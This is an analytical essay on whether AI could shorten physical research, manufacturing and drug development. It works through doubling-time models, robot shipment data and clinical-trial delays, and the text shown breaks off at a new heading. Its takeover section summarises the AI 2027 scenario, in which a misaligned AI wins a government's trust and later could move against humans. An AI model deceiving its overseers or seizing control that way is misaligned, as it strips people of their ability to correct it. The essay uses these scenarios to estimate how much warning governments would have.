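# Why evidence of AI-driven physical compression may arrive only late

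## What is AI-driven physical compression, and what would count as evidence of it?

Physical compression happens when artificial intelligence (AI) shortens the time needed for physical research, engineering, manufacturing and deployment. A drug, battery, robot or fighter aircraft begins as a design. Engineers then have to turn the design into an object, show that it works and is safe, produce it in quantity and get it into use, which takes years for most complex products. People who study advanced AI disagree about how much AI could shorten this process, and about whether outsiders would notice at first if it did.

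Noticing rapid industrial growth matters because such growth could shift the balance of power. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue that a nation ahead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. They add that if industry grew faster, AI systems could, other things equal, overthrow humanity sooner. A government might reasonably want to see signs of such growth before adopting strong countermeasures. The late-evidence argument is that the chance to act may have passed by the time clear public signs appear.

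### Faster work, more money and better software

The simplest measure of physical compression is the design-to-artifact cycle time, which runs from the start of a design to a working, tested physical object. Engineers usually need more than one round of designing, building, testing and learning from the results, so the total depends on both the number of rounds and the length of each. Suppose a hypothetical engine needs five rounds, each with four weeks of design and eight weeks of building and testing, for a total of sixty weeks. If AI reduced the design time to zero, forty weeks of building and testing would remain. If better designs also cut the number of rounds from five to two, the total would fall to sixteen weeks.

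How far AI can reduce the number of rounds is uncertain. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei argued that experiments and hardware design have a certain latency, and that researchers must repeat them some irreducible number of times to learn things that nobody can deduce.

Higher spending can raise output without making development any faster, and this can look like compression. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) compared the growth of output before and after sudden shocks in demand. American fighter production had been growing by a factor of 1.25 a year, and in the Second World War the factor rose to 2.8. Synthetic rubber went from no growth to a factor of 4.65. State money and wartime orders caused these increases, and the output figures alone don't show whether a new aircraft took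 any less time to develop. Forecasts about AI need to be read with the same care. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI systems that coached human workers and planned their factories could raise physical output about tenfold. Their estimate combines roughly a doubling from better individual work, a tripling from better-run firms, and another doubling from people leaving office work for manual jobs, which is just an increase in labour.

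Software progress is also separate from physical compression. A company that has trained an AI model can run millions of copies at once, whereas a company with a perfect humanoid robot would, as Davidson and Hadshar point out, need years to make millions of them. Higher test scores, more code, and promising molecules that exist only in simulation are therefore not evidence of physical compression.

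### The stages of a physical product

Compression could happen at any stage between the first drawing and routine use, and each stage leaves different traces.

| Stage | Ends with | What a shorter time would look like in data |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A specification complete enough to build | Fewer weeks from project start to final drawings, with no rise in later corrections |
| Prototype | A working, tested object | First flights, first runs or first samples soon after a project opens; shorter gaps between versions |
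| Validation | An approval, a certificate or a passed trial | Less time between first test and approval than earlier products of the same class needed |
| Production | Regular output at the planned rate | Fewer months from groundbreaking to first unit; yearly output that doubles sooner |
| Deployment | Routine use | Installed numbers and hours of use that climb sooner after the first sale |
| Public report | Checked, published information | A shorter gap between an event and the paper, company filing or statistic that records it |

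Companies usually keep their design and prototype records private, so outsiders mostly see what happens from validation onwards. The dates of those later stages are public, but they can be explained in several ways. The validation lag, which is the time that trials, testing and certification take once a design exists, may be short because the product is strong or because there is an emergency, even if AI played no part. For example, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, which Amodei cites to show how much faster things go when a product works really well.

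Location alone can also make a threefold difference to how long a factory takes to build. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, while equivalent projects outside China typically take two years or more, according to Denain and Rivière. An AI-planned factory would have to beat the best local precedent before its speed was much evidence of AI-driven compression.

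Analysts often describe growth in output by its doubling time. Denain and Rivière put 2025 production at about 16,000 humanoid robots, with a doubling time of six months, and about 570,000 robotic arms, with a doubling time of about eight years. Most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, and Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid trend probably anomalous. If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, they find it plausible that humanoid production could reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030, some 300 to 600 times the 2025 figure. Their analysis assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole expansion, so even an increase that large would not by itself show that AI had made industry faster.

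Deployment can be slow after the engineering is done. One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects ten to twenty years between a fully capable humanoid prototype and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. The speaker compares this with Waymo, whose driverless taxis basically work but will need years to reach most of the market.

Everyone else learns of the product only when the public report appears, though the report adds nothing to the product itself. The reporting lag is the time between an event and its appearance in public, checked information. How long people wait also depends on which indicator they follow. Leading indicators move before the change people want to detect, as orders for machine tools move before factory output. Lagging indicators, such as national income, move after the change.

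Good evidence of physical compression would therefore need start and end dates for a stage, earlier products of the same kind for comparison, and a reason to credit AI rather than money, urgency or a lenient regulator. One such reason would be that firms that rely heavily on AI finish sooner than equally well-funded rivals that do not. This pattern would also have to recur across many products, since any industry has an occasional fast project.

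### Three expectations

Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known hopeful case for the idea in October 2024. He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and guessed that it would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He was very sceptical of a century of progress in a single year, because the speed of cells, animals and patients limits how fast experiments can go. Part of his speed-up comes from developing drugs in about a year from start to finish, which would be physical compression. Another part comes from researchers pursuing many independent discoveries in parallel, which could produce many more results in a decade even if no single project went faster.

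AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a much more abrupt change. AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In one of the scenario's two endings, a misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its developers intended, wins the American government's trust, and December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of controlling their future. The factories come afterwards, in 2028, when the United States and China set up special economic zones with few rules. AI manages the construction in detail, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million new robots a month. Medicines still move through the American drug regulator at "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow) speed". In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that existing factories would be converted about five times as fast as in the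 Second World War, but say they are very uncertain. They also describe the timeline as roughly their single most likely one, though their median date for human-level AI is later.

Davidson and Hadshar call this kind of self-reinforcing growth, in which automated factories build more automated factories, an industrial explosion. They expect it to start later than the rapid improvement of AI software and to run more slowly at first. They tentatively estimate that the first doubling of self-replicating robots would take on the order of a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling of the world's robots.

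In AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and predict that its effects will be profound but gradual, even if the technology itself keeps advancing fast. They expect this because developers have to turn models into products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt, and a more capable model does not remove the limits on how fast each step can happen. Benefits and harms come with deployment, so society has many points at which it can intervene.

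*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, disputes this account mainly for uses of AI that need no new machinery. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals having decided to adopt it. It acknowledges more barriers in industry where AI needs new robots and refitted factories, but does not treat them as insurmountable.

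Little physical compression will be visible at first if AI's physical effects are slow, or if they start late and then grow fast. For some years, then, both camps could take its absence as confirmation, though it hardly helps to decide between the two views. A mistake could be large. Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI as Normal Technology that if they turn out to be wrong, they will more likely be wrong wholesale than slightly.

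### The argument that evidence would come late

Set out in premises, the late-evidence argument runs as follows.

1. Physical compression begins small. Its first output stays below the detection threshold, the size at which a change stands out from ordinary variation in the data people watch.
2. Validation delays its products. Trials and certification can hold back a design for years, even if AI produced the design in days.
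3. The companies and states that own the fastest programmes have commercial and military reasons to hide them.
4. Scientific publication and official statistics trail the events they record.
5. People could lose control over AI within the delay that these causes create.

If all five hold, clear public evidence of physical compression may arrive too late to help anyone keep control.

Researchers can test the claims about small beginnings, validation, secrecy and publication against, respectively, the growth of past industries, approval times, the history of secret weapons programmes and the calendars of statistical offices. The past is an imperfect guide because no one has yet seen AI direct an industry. Adding the delays together would overstate the total because they overlap. For example, a company can keep a product secret while testing it.

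The argument also depends on every informative sign arriving late. One reliable leading indicator would weaken it considerably, even if approved products and national accounts lagged by years.

The claim about losing control depends on a theory of takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. There is no past takeover to measure. Davidson and Hadshar think many routes to takeover involve new physical infrastructure under AI control, and on those routes people could see the construction beforehand. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. But people may lose the means to prevent an open attack well before it comes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, calls the time when people lose most of their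 ability to reduce the risk from AI the "point of no return", and in the scenario it comes before the large robot build-out.

How much warning is possible depends on the same theory. Warning time is the interval between when a growing activity crosses the detection threshold and when it becomes large enough to determine who holds power. Data can establish when the interval starts, but when it ends depends on what a takeover requires. Usable warning is the warning time minus the reporting lag and the response time. The reporting lag is the time checked information takes to reach the public, and the response time is the time institutions then need to agree on a measure and put it into effect.

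Suppose, again with invented figures, that an analyst with complete data could tell robot production apart from normal growth eighteen months before that production gave someone decisive power. If the statistics came out a year late and a law or treaty then took nine months to come into force, it would do so three months too late.

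## How long can fast growth from a small base go unnoticed?

To estimate the warning time, an analyst needs three quantities: the doubling time of the growing activity, the detection threshold, and the decisive size, at which the activity determines who holds power. If the doubling time T stays constant, the number of doublings between the two sizes is

N = log₂(decisive size ÷ detection threshold)

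and the warning time is T × N.

Suppose analysts would notice automated industry once it produced as much as 1% of today's output, and whoever controlled it would hold decisive power at 50%. The decisive size is then fifty times the threshold, which makes N about 5.6. If the sector doubled every year, the warning would last 5.6 years. No published forecast lies behind these numbers, which serve only as an illustration. (If the sector had to match the whole of the remaining economy, and so make up half of an enlarged total, it would need about one more doubling.)

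The starting size does not appear in the formula. A sector that starts at a millionth of the economy goes unnoticed for longer than one that starts at a thousandth, but both take the same 5.6 years to grow from 1% to 50%. A small base therefore delays the evidence and the danger equally. The evidence comes late relative to the danger only if the detection threshold is high, the decisive size is low, or the doubling time shrinks as the sector grows.

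A low decisive size would be the worst of these. If an arsenal worth 1% of output were enough to win a war, N would be zero and there would be no warning, however slowly the arsenal grew.

### Why national output is a poor detector

A sector's contribution to total growth is roughly its share of the economy times its own growth rate. A sector that doubles in a year therefore adds 0.1 percentage points if it starts at 0.1% of the economy, and 1 point if it starts at 1%.

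Ordinary booms and recessions move annual growth by a percentage point or more, so nobody would notice a change of 0.1 points. Even very large technological changes can be hard to find in growth figures. As a participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points out, electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed material life, yet American growth has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century.

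The robot industry is still far below 0.1% of the world economy. In *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, valued a year's installations of industrial robots at a record $16.7 billion, or about 0.015% of a world economy of somewhat over $100 trillion. If sales doubled every year, they would pass 0.1% of today's output after about three years and 1% after about six. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which the whole physical economy grows faster as automated factories become a larger share of it.

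An analyst who watched robot sales would see the change much sooner than one who watched national output. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). Another 60,000 robots would have roughly doubled that growth rate. They would have cost less than $2 billion, an amount that would have to double about nine times to reach 1% of world output. Robot sales vary from year to year, so a cautious analyst might want to see an excess four times as large before believing it, which would take two of those doublings. At one doubling a year, robot sales would still give about seven years' more warning, provided the new robots were sold in the market that the IFR counts.

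### When the doubling time shrinks

The warning is shorter if growth speeds up. Let the growth rate itself double each time the sector has doubled m times. After n doublings, the next one takes about T × 2^(−n/m). Adding up the time over N doublings, with n treated as continuous, gives

warning time = T × (m ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−N/m))

where ln 2 is about 0.69 and T is the doubling time at the moment of detection. With T at one year and the sector growing from 1% to 50%, the warning is about 3.9 years for m = 5, 3.2 years for m = 3 and 1.4 years for m = 1.

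These figures are based on a sector that still takes a year to double when people first notice it. But growth may have been accelerating for years before that, and the smaller the sector was at the start, the more its doubling time could have shortened before anyone noticed. Suppose the sector had a one-year doubling time at 0.015% of output, the present level of robot sales. It would double six times before reaching 1%, and by then each doubling would take much less than a year.

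| Growth rate doubles after | Warning if doubling takes a year at 1% | Warning from 1% if doubling took a year at 0.015% | Warning from 0.1% if doubling took a year at 0.015% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.6 years | 5.6 years | 9.0 years |
| 5 doublings | 3.9 years | 1.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 3 doublings | 3.2 years | 9 months | 2.0 years |
| 1 doubling | 1.4 years | 8 days | 2.6 months |

With m = 3, the sector would grow unnoticed for more than three years and then go from 1% to 50% in nine months. Governments would need twenty-one months of warning, given the delays assumed earlier of a year for statistics and nine months for a response. Constant yearly doubling would give them almost four years more than they need. Even the mildest acceleration considered here, m = 5, would leave them no time to spare if it had begun at 0.015%.

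The eight days are not a serious estimate, since the robots would be doubling in under six days when they reached 1% and soon after that in hours. Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the shortest plausible doubling time, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

### From better-directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar give estimates for both T and m. They divide an industrial explosion into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then controls robots in fully autonomous factories, and finally uses nanotechnology, very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. They expect machines to get smaller because small objects are faster to build.

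AI-directed human labour would start from a large base because it would use existing workers and factories, with phones or other sensors that let an AI watch each worker and give advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar think it could in principle spread quite quickly, though human adaptability and regulation would affect the pace. If the tenfold rise in physical output that they estimate took ten years, output would grow by about 26% a year. Even a doubling in ten years would mean 7% a year, which would be hard to miss in a rich country. If this stage came first, people would have clear evidence before robot factories multiplied. Evidence could still be late if the economy moved almost straight to robots, or if only a few firms or armies used AI to direct their workers.

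To estimate the doubling time for robots, Davidson and Hadshar mainly compare what factories produce in a year with what the factories are worth. In 2022 American manufacturing added value equal to about half of its physical capital, so factories that made only more factories could double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this estimate because complex factories often take more than a year to build and human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital. But automated factories can run day and night, and AI management might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, so their final estimate is roughly a year or less.

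Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on a second calculation, of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000, so if it cost about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But a doubling robot population would need new factories, and building those in weeks would be extremely expensive, so they lengthen the estimate to one or two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less, assuming that AI removes the cost of the human cognitive work that now goes into making a robot.

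They are less certain than "about a year" might suggest, since the appendix to their research note ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". They also observe that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years when demand was high. Warning time is proportional to the doubling time, T, so at three years per doubling, the 5.6 years in the constant case would become seventeen.

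The estimate of m is weaker. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same resources produce twice as many of them, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar had no trustworthy data on how quickly robots get cheaper, so they borrowed figures from other sectors. Halving costs has taken 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in hardware industries, 2 to 10 in energy, and about 3 in the economy as a whole. Computer chips needed only a fifth of a doubling, which they call a famous outlier. They conclude that robots will probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. Across that range, the warning varies from 1.4 to 3.9 years, even when acceleration starts only at detection.

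### An economy that can build its own workers

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates a similar doubling time using a different method. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that this AI could also operate robots well enough to replace manual workers, and that no other technology improves.

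He starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and companion tables that list each industry's equipment and buildings. The latest detailed set covers 2017. An economy that can manufacture its own workers can turn its whole surplus into new capacity, and the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest growth this allows. It is the highest rate at which all industries can grow in step while the output of every product still covers inputs to other industries, replacement of worn-out equipment, and expansion.

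Binder finds that the economy could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If people consumed half the output and reinvested the rest, it would double every 20 months. In the more technical *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, he also assumes that robot bodies cost ten times as much and that replacing workers takes ten times as much computing. Doubling then takes just over two years if equipment is used as intensively as it is today.

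Those rates describe an economy already devoted to machinery, metals and construction, whereas today's produces mostly consumer goods and services. The transition takes longer. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder first considers a simple case, in which investors put a fraction f of existing output each year into an autonomous sector that reinvests everything and grows at rate r. If producing one unit of output a year requires v units of capital, the new sector matches the old economy after

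(1 ÷ r) × ln(1 + rv ÷ f)

years, and total output has then doubled. Investing 13% of national output, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, brings that moment after about five years. Investing 0.1% brings it after about twelve. Dividing the investment by 130 thus delays the doubling by only seven years.

A programme that diverted 13% of national output would show up in investment figures in the first year. If it diverted only 0.1%, the autonomous sector would produce less than 1% of the country's output for roughly its first five years. At a constant growth rate, it would then take about seven more years to match the rest of the economy, which leaves a long warning period even if the early growth goes unnoticed.

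Binder's fuller model has 71 separate sectors. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because present output is small compared with what rapid growth requires. Utilities, mainly electricity, are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. If all equipment runs around the clock, utilities' first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. Their output grows eightfold in 4.9 years, compared with 7.2 years if every doubling took as long as the first. Doubling times can shrink without any new technology, because more of the economy turns to making capital goods.

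Better production methods would shorten doubling times further, since present methods suit expensive labour and human workplaces. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder assumes an economy without offices and other things that only human workers need, with factories closer to the best current practice and some durable equipment replaced by cheaper, shorter-lived machines. He also considers methods that use more labour and less capital, including some from as far back as 1947. His central estimate for the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

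Construction delays limit this acceleration, and they matter more as growth gets faster. If new capital becomes useful only after a delay of τ years, Binder's simplest model gives a growth rate g that satisfies g = r × e^(−gτ), where r is the rate without any delay. With a half-year delay, a sector that would otherwise double every six months doubles about every nine, and one that would otherwise double every two months doubles about every five. Tripling r therefore only roughly halves the actual doubling time, so the growth rate could not keep doubling with every doubling of the robot population unless building times also fell.

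All of these results depend on AI being able to replace human labour almost completely. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because the input-output tables help to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could expand, not whether anyone will build one.

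### Today's robots and false alarms

Denain and Rivière found that growth differs widely between types of robot. The last column below shows how long each type would take to increase its yearly output tenfold at its recent pace.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Time to tenfold output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 1.7 years |
| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | 10 months | 2.8 years |
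| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months | 27 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months | 12 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months | 9 years |

These trends could change quickly if robots became much more useful. Denain and Rivière compare past demand shocks to suggest how large the change might be. Soviet tank production had been growing by a factor of 1.32 a year, which rose to 1.91 in the Second World War. For American tanks, the factor rose from 2.57 to 4.47. In the cases they consider most comparable, the growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. The increase was far above that range for synthetic rubber and below it for the small piloted drones used in the Ukraine war, where the factor rose from 1.11 to 1.32.

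If Denain and Rivière's range applies to robots, output would double every 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and every 10 to 16 months for mature types such as arms. So with a rush of orders, human-run industry could double its robot output about as fast as Davidson and Hadshar, or Binder, expect automated industry to double.

Humanoids are an even less reliable sign, partly because few buyers put them to productive work. Denain and Rivière also distrust the six-month doubling time because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. The trend nevertheless continued into 2026. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). That was nearly 300% more than a year earlier, or close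 to two doublings in twelve months.

Other counts for the same half-year differ widely:

- Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, counted 19,100, as WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reported.
- The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 and a rise of 432%, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*.
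- A Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).
- Another Chinese industry report put the country's shipments above 40,000, as Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, reported.

The highest count is about twice the lowest. Different definitions of a humanoid may explain some of the gap. The manufacturer Unitree objects to its rival Agibot counting wheeled robots as humanoids, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

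El Diario Web also breaks down shipments by use. Entertainment accounted for 33.6%, research and the production of training data for 27%, guiding visitors for 19%, manufacturing for 12.8% and logistics for 4.9%. Smart Analytics Global reported that over 70% of shipments went to "industrial and commercial applications", but that category could include a robot that greets customers in a shop. Going by the more detailed breakdown, anyone who took the nearly 300% growth as a sign of self-expanding industry would have been reacting mainly to robots that perform, guide visitors or help to train other robots.

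False alarms of this kind encourage people to wait for larger numbers, which is one way a small base can delay evidence. An analyst who ignored humanoids until output reached 500,000 a year, about five doublings above the 2025 level, would wait two and a half years at the recent pace.

Faster growth in a large, slow-growing category would justify less caution. If the doubling time for robotic arms fell from eight years to one, that would be much stronger evidence than another year of nearly 300% growth in humanoids, because factories buy arms to make things. The faster growth could still come from a human-run investment boom, but not from the product being new.

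### Resource limits and tasks that resist automation

Shortages of materials or energy could slow growth before it reached a decisive size, but Binder finds most of these effects modest. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would have little effect on total output. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, costlier metal ores lower the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Oil is the main exception, because building the capital for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the oil supply. Binder expects doubling times closer to two years than one if solar power, batteries and nuclear plants replaced fossil fuels.

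One commenter on *Part 1* suggested that computer chips could also hold back growth after several doublings, since advanced chip production is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, but acknowledged that he had not investigated the problem in detail.

If production needs many tasks together, the ones that improve slowly can hold back all the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that these weak links restrain explosive growth, though they describe their paper as very preliminary. Physical work may be especially slow to automate. In a numerical example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), AI automates a cognitive task after about 11.5 years and a physical one only after about 92.

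The 92 years in the example follow from assuming that the physical task requires 100 million times the computing power the world has at the start, and that the supply grows by only about 22% a year. Production of AI chips has recently doubled roughly every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. If total computing power also doubled yearly, the 92 years would shrink to about 27. That is still a long time, but nobody knows how much computing power physical work requires.

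Binder replies to the weak-link objection that people freed from automated tasks could do the remaining ones. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. 80,000 Hours takes the objection further, acknowledging that there may be so many tasks robots can't do, or aren't allowed to do, that an industrial explosion never starts. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) fairly criticizes people who expect bottlenecks for often failing to say how much growth the bottlenecks would still permit.

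Warning time depends on which obstacle slows growth, because different obstacles would act at different points. Scarce energy or slow construction would lengthen each doubling, giving people more time to notice and respond. Slow adoption, or a ban that was later lifted, might only postpone the start, leaving the interval between detection and decisive size as short as before. A shortage of human workers for the last few tasks could come too late to help. In the example that runs from 1% to 50% of output, if the shortage began only after a twentyfold expansion, 4.3 of the 5.6 doublings would already have happened.

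## How far do clinical trials and certification hide faster design?

New medicines have to pass years of tests before anyone can sell them, so faster design shortens only part of the wait. Suppose a company takes four years to discover a drug, and trials and regulatory review take another eight. If AI makes discovery four times faster, the company needs nine years instead of twelve.

The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that speeding up only part of a calculation brings limited gains. If a share p of the original time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes

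1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

times faster. In the example p is one third and s is four, which gives 1.33. Even instant discovery would give only 1.5, because the eight years of trials and review would remain.

Approvals would also reflect old design methods. Suppose that discovery becomes four times faster for every project begun from 2027, and that companies start the same number of projects each year. The first fast projects would finish discovery in 2028 and win approval in 2036. Until then, the yearly number of approvals would be the same as without AI. Between 2036 and 2039 it would double, because the last slow projects would arrive together with the first fast ones. Then it would return to its old level, unless companies had also started more projects or fewer drugs had failed.

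### What drug companies report

Real drugs take about as long as the one in the example. CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery* cites a figure from the industry lobby group PhRMA that bringing a drug to market takes 10 to 15 years. In the same article, Novartis said it had cut its average time from the start of a project to a drug candidate from three years to between 18 months and two years. That saves 12 to 18 months, or roughly 7 to 15% of the 10 to 15 years.

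Novo Nordisk says it used to need about eight rounds of designing, making and testing new molecules, at eight weeks each, and now needs three rounds of four weeks. That cuts the work from about 64 weeks to 12, which is more than five times faster but saves only about a year. These are the companies' own figures, and drugmakers have reasons to present their AI spending as a success.

AI can save time in trials as well. Sanofi said an AI-enabled approach let it skip a dose-selection study for its asthma treatment lunsekimig, saving at least a year. But Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor who helped count AI-enabled drugs in trials, told CNA he didn't expect such drugs to win approval any faster, because human trials and regulators are bottlenecks.

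Nearly nine in ten conventional drugs fail in clinical trials, so AI could also increase approvals by picking better candidates. The evidence is thin. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from biotechs built around AI advance from Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, compared with 29% across the industry. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) describes an earlier analysis, from 2024, that found a Phase 2 success rate of 40% and no advantage over conventional drugs. Both analyses cover few drugs, and much of their disagreement comes from what they compare AI drugs with. If the higher figures held up, 55% more drugs would get through Phase 2, but the phase would not be any shorter.

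### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

Two drugs often appear as test cases for AI design. Rentosertib, from the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Zasocitinib is a psoriasis pill that the Japanese drugmaker Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics in 2022 for $4 billion upfront.

| Stage | Rentosertib | Zasocitinib |
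|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2019 to February 2021 | Before 2021 |
| Phase 2 | 2023 to 2024, 71 patients treated for 12 weeks | August 2021 to September 2022, 259 patients treated for 12 weeks |
| Phase 3 | From September 2026, 320 patients treated for 52 weeks, expected to run until the end of 2029 | From late 2023, 1,801 patients in two trials, first results in December 2025 |
| US application | None yet | Accepted in September 2026 |
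| Likely first decision | About 2030, if the trial succeeds | First quarter of 2027 |

Rentosertib took 18 months to go from choosing a target, the protein that a drug acts on, to a drug candidate. Conventional methods would have taken three to four years, according to *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026). If approval comes in 2030, the whole path will have taken about eleven years instead of roughly twelve and a half to thirteen and a half. That date may be optimistic, because the trial's lead investigator expects three to four years from the start of Phase 3 to approval "under favorable conditions", as Insilico Medicine (2026) reported when the first patient received the drug.

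Nobody knows yet whether rentosertib works. In Phase 2, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. But the 71 patients were split among four groups, so each result comes from fewer than twenty people. Phase 3 will measure how fast lung capacity declines over a year at 47 Chinese hospitals, and neither doctors nor patients will know who gets the drug.

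The evidence for zasocitinib is much stronger. Its two main Phase 3 trials compared it with both a placebo and an existing drug. Takeda announced that about 70% of patients taking zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. In a separate trial, it cleared the skin completely in over 35% of patients, more than 2.5 times the rate for Bristol Myers Squibb's rival pill Sotyktu.

It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to AI. Insilico makes the larger claim. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) reports that one AI system "prioritized" the target, a protein called TNIK, and another generated and optimised the molecule. The company has described the work in peer-reviewed papers, but they are largely its own account. Ranking a target highly is also a smaller achievement than discovering unaided that it matters. Human researchers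 still chose what to pursue, made the molecules and tested them.

The press also calls zasocitinib AI-designed. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* uses the label without explaining it. Nimbus designed the molecule with software from Schrödinger, a company best known for physics simulations of how tightly molecules bind to proteins. Zasocitinib counts as AI-designed if AI includes any advanced computation, but it may not if the term covers only systems that learn from data. The drug is good evidence that computers help chemists, but weak evidence about the AI models that now worry forecasters.

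Both drugs are old designs. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves zasocitinib in early 2027, the molecule will date from 2020 or earlier, at least two years before the release of ChatGPT. A molecule that AI designs in 2026 would reach the market around 2035 if it progressed at rentosertib's pace.

### Has a regulator approved an AI-designed drug?

The answer depends on what "designed" means. Singh wrote in February 2026 that the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 new drugs approved by 9 October, and neither rentosertib nor zasocitinib is among them. The list gives names, dates and uses but not design methods, so we can't rule out that AI helped with some of them.

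Insilico describes its new trial as the first Phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. If that is right, probably no such drug will have received ordinary approval by the end of 2026, since approval normally follows Phase 3.

AI made a smaller contribution to Mprosevir, a COVID-19 treatment from Westlake University and its partners that China conditionally approved in 2026. According to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*, the researchers screened a library of 49 billion compounds in the laboratory, which left just over 100 candidates. An AI model then picked nine of these in a few days, and six of the nine proved highly active. The team knew from the start which viral protein it wanted to block, and the molecule came from an existing library, so AI sped up a search that people had set up.

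Mprosevir took three and a half years from initial discovery to the end of its trials. That is fast for a medicine but slow compared with Pfizer's Paxlovid, which blocks the same viral protein. Pfizer's chemists first made Paxlovid's active ingredient in July 2020, and the FDA gave the drug emergency authorisation in December 2021. Pfizer had a head start from earlier work on the SARS virus and worked with far greater urgency, but the comparison still makes it hard to attribute Mprosevir's speed to AI. *我国首款AI辅助创新药获批上市* (刘, 2026) reports that Huang Jing, a Westlake scientist, sees AI saving money and effort in drug research but not yet transforming the whole system.

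The disease matters at least as much as the design method. A COVID-19 patient recovers or gets worse within days. In *A phase 2/3 study of S-217622 in participants with SARS-CoV-2 infection*, which tested another drug of this type, earlier patients took the drug for only five days. Patients on rentosertib have to take it for a year.

### Which parts of the eight years could shrink

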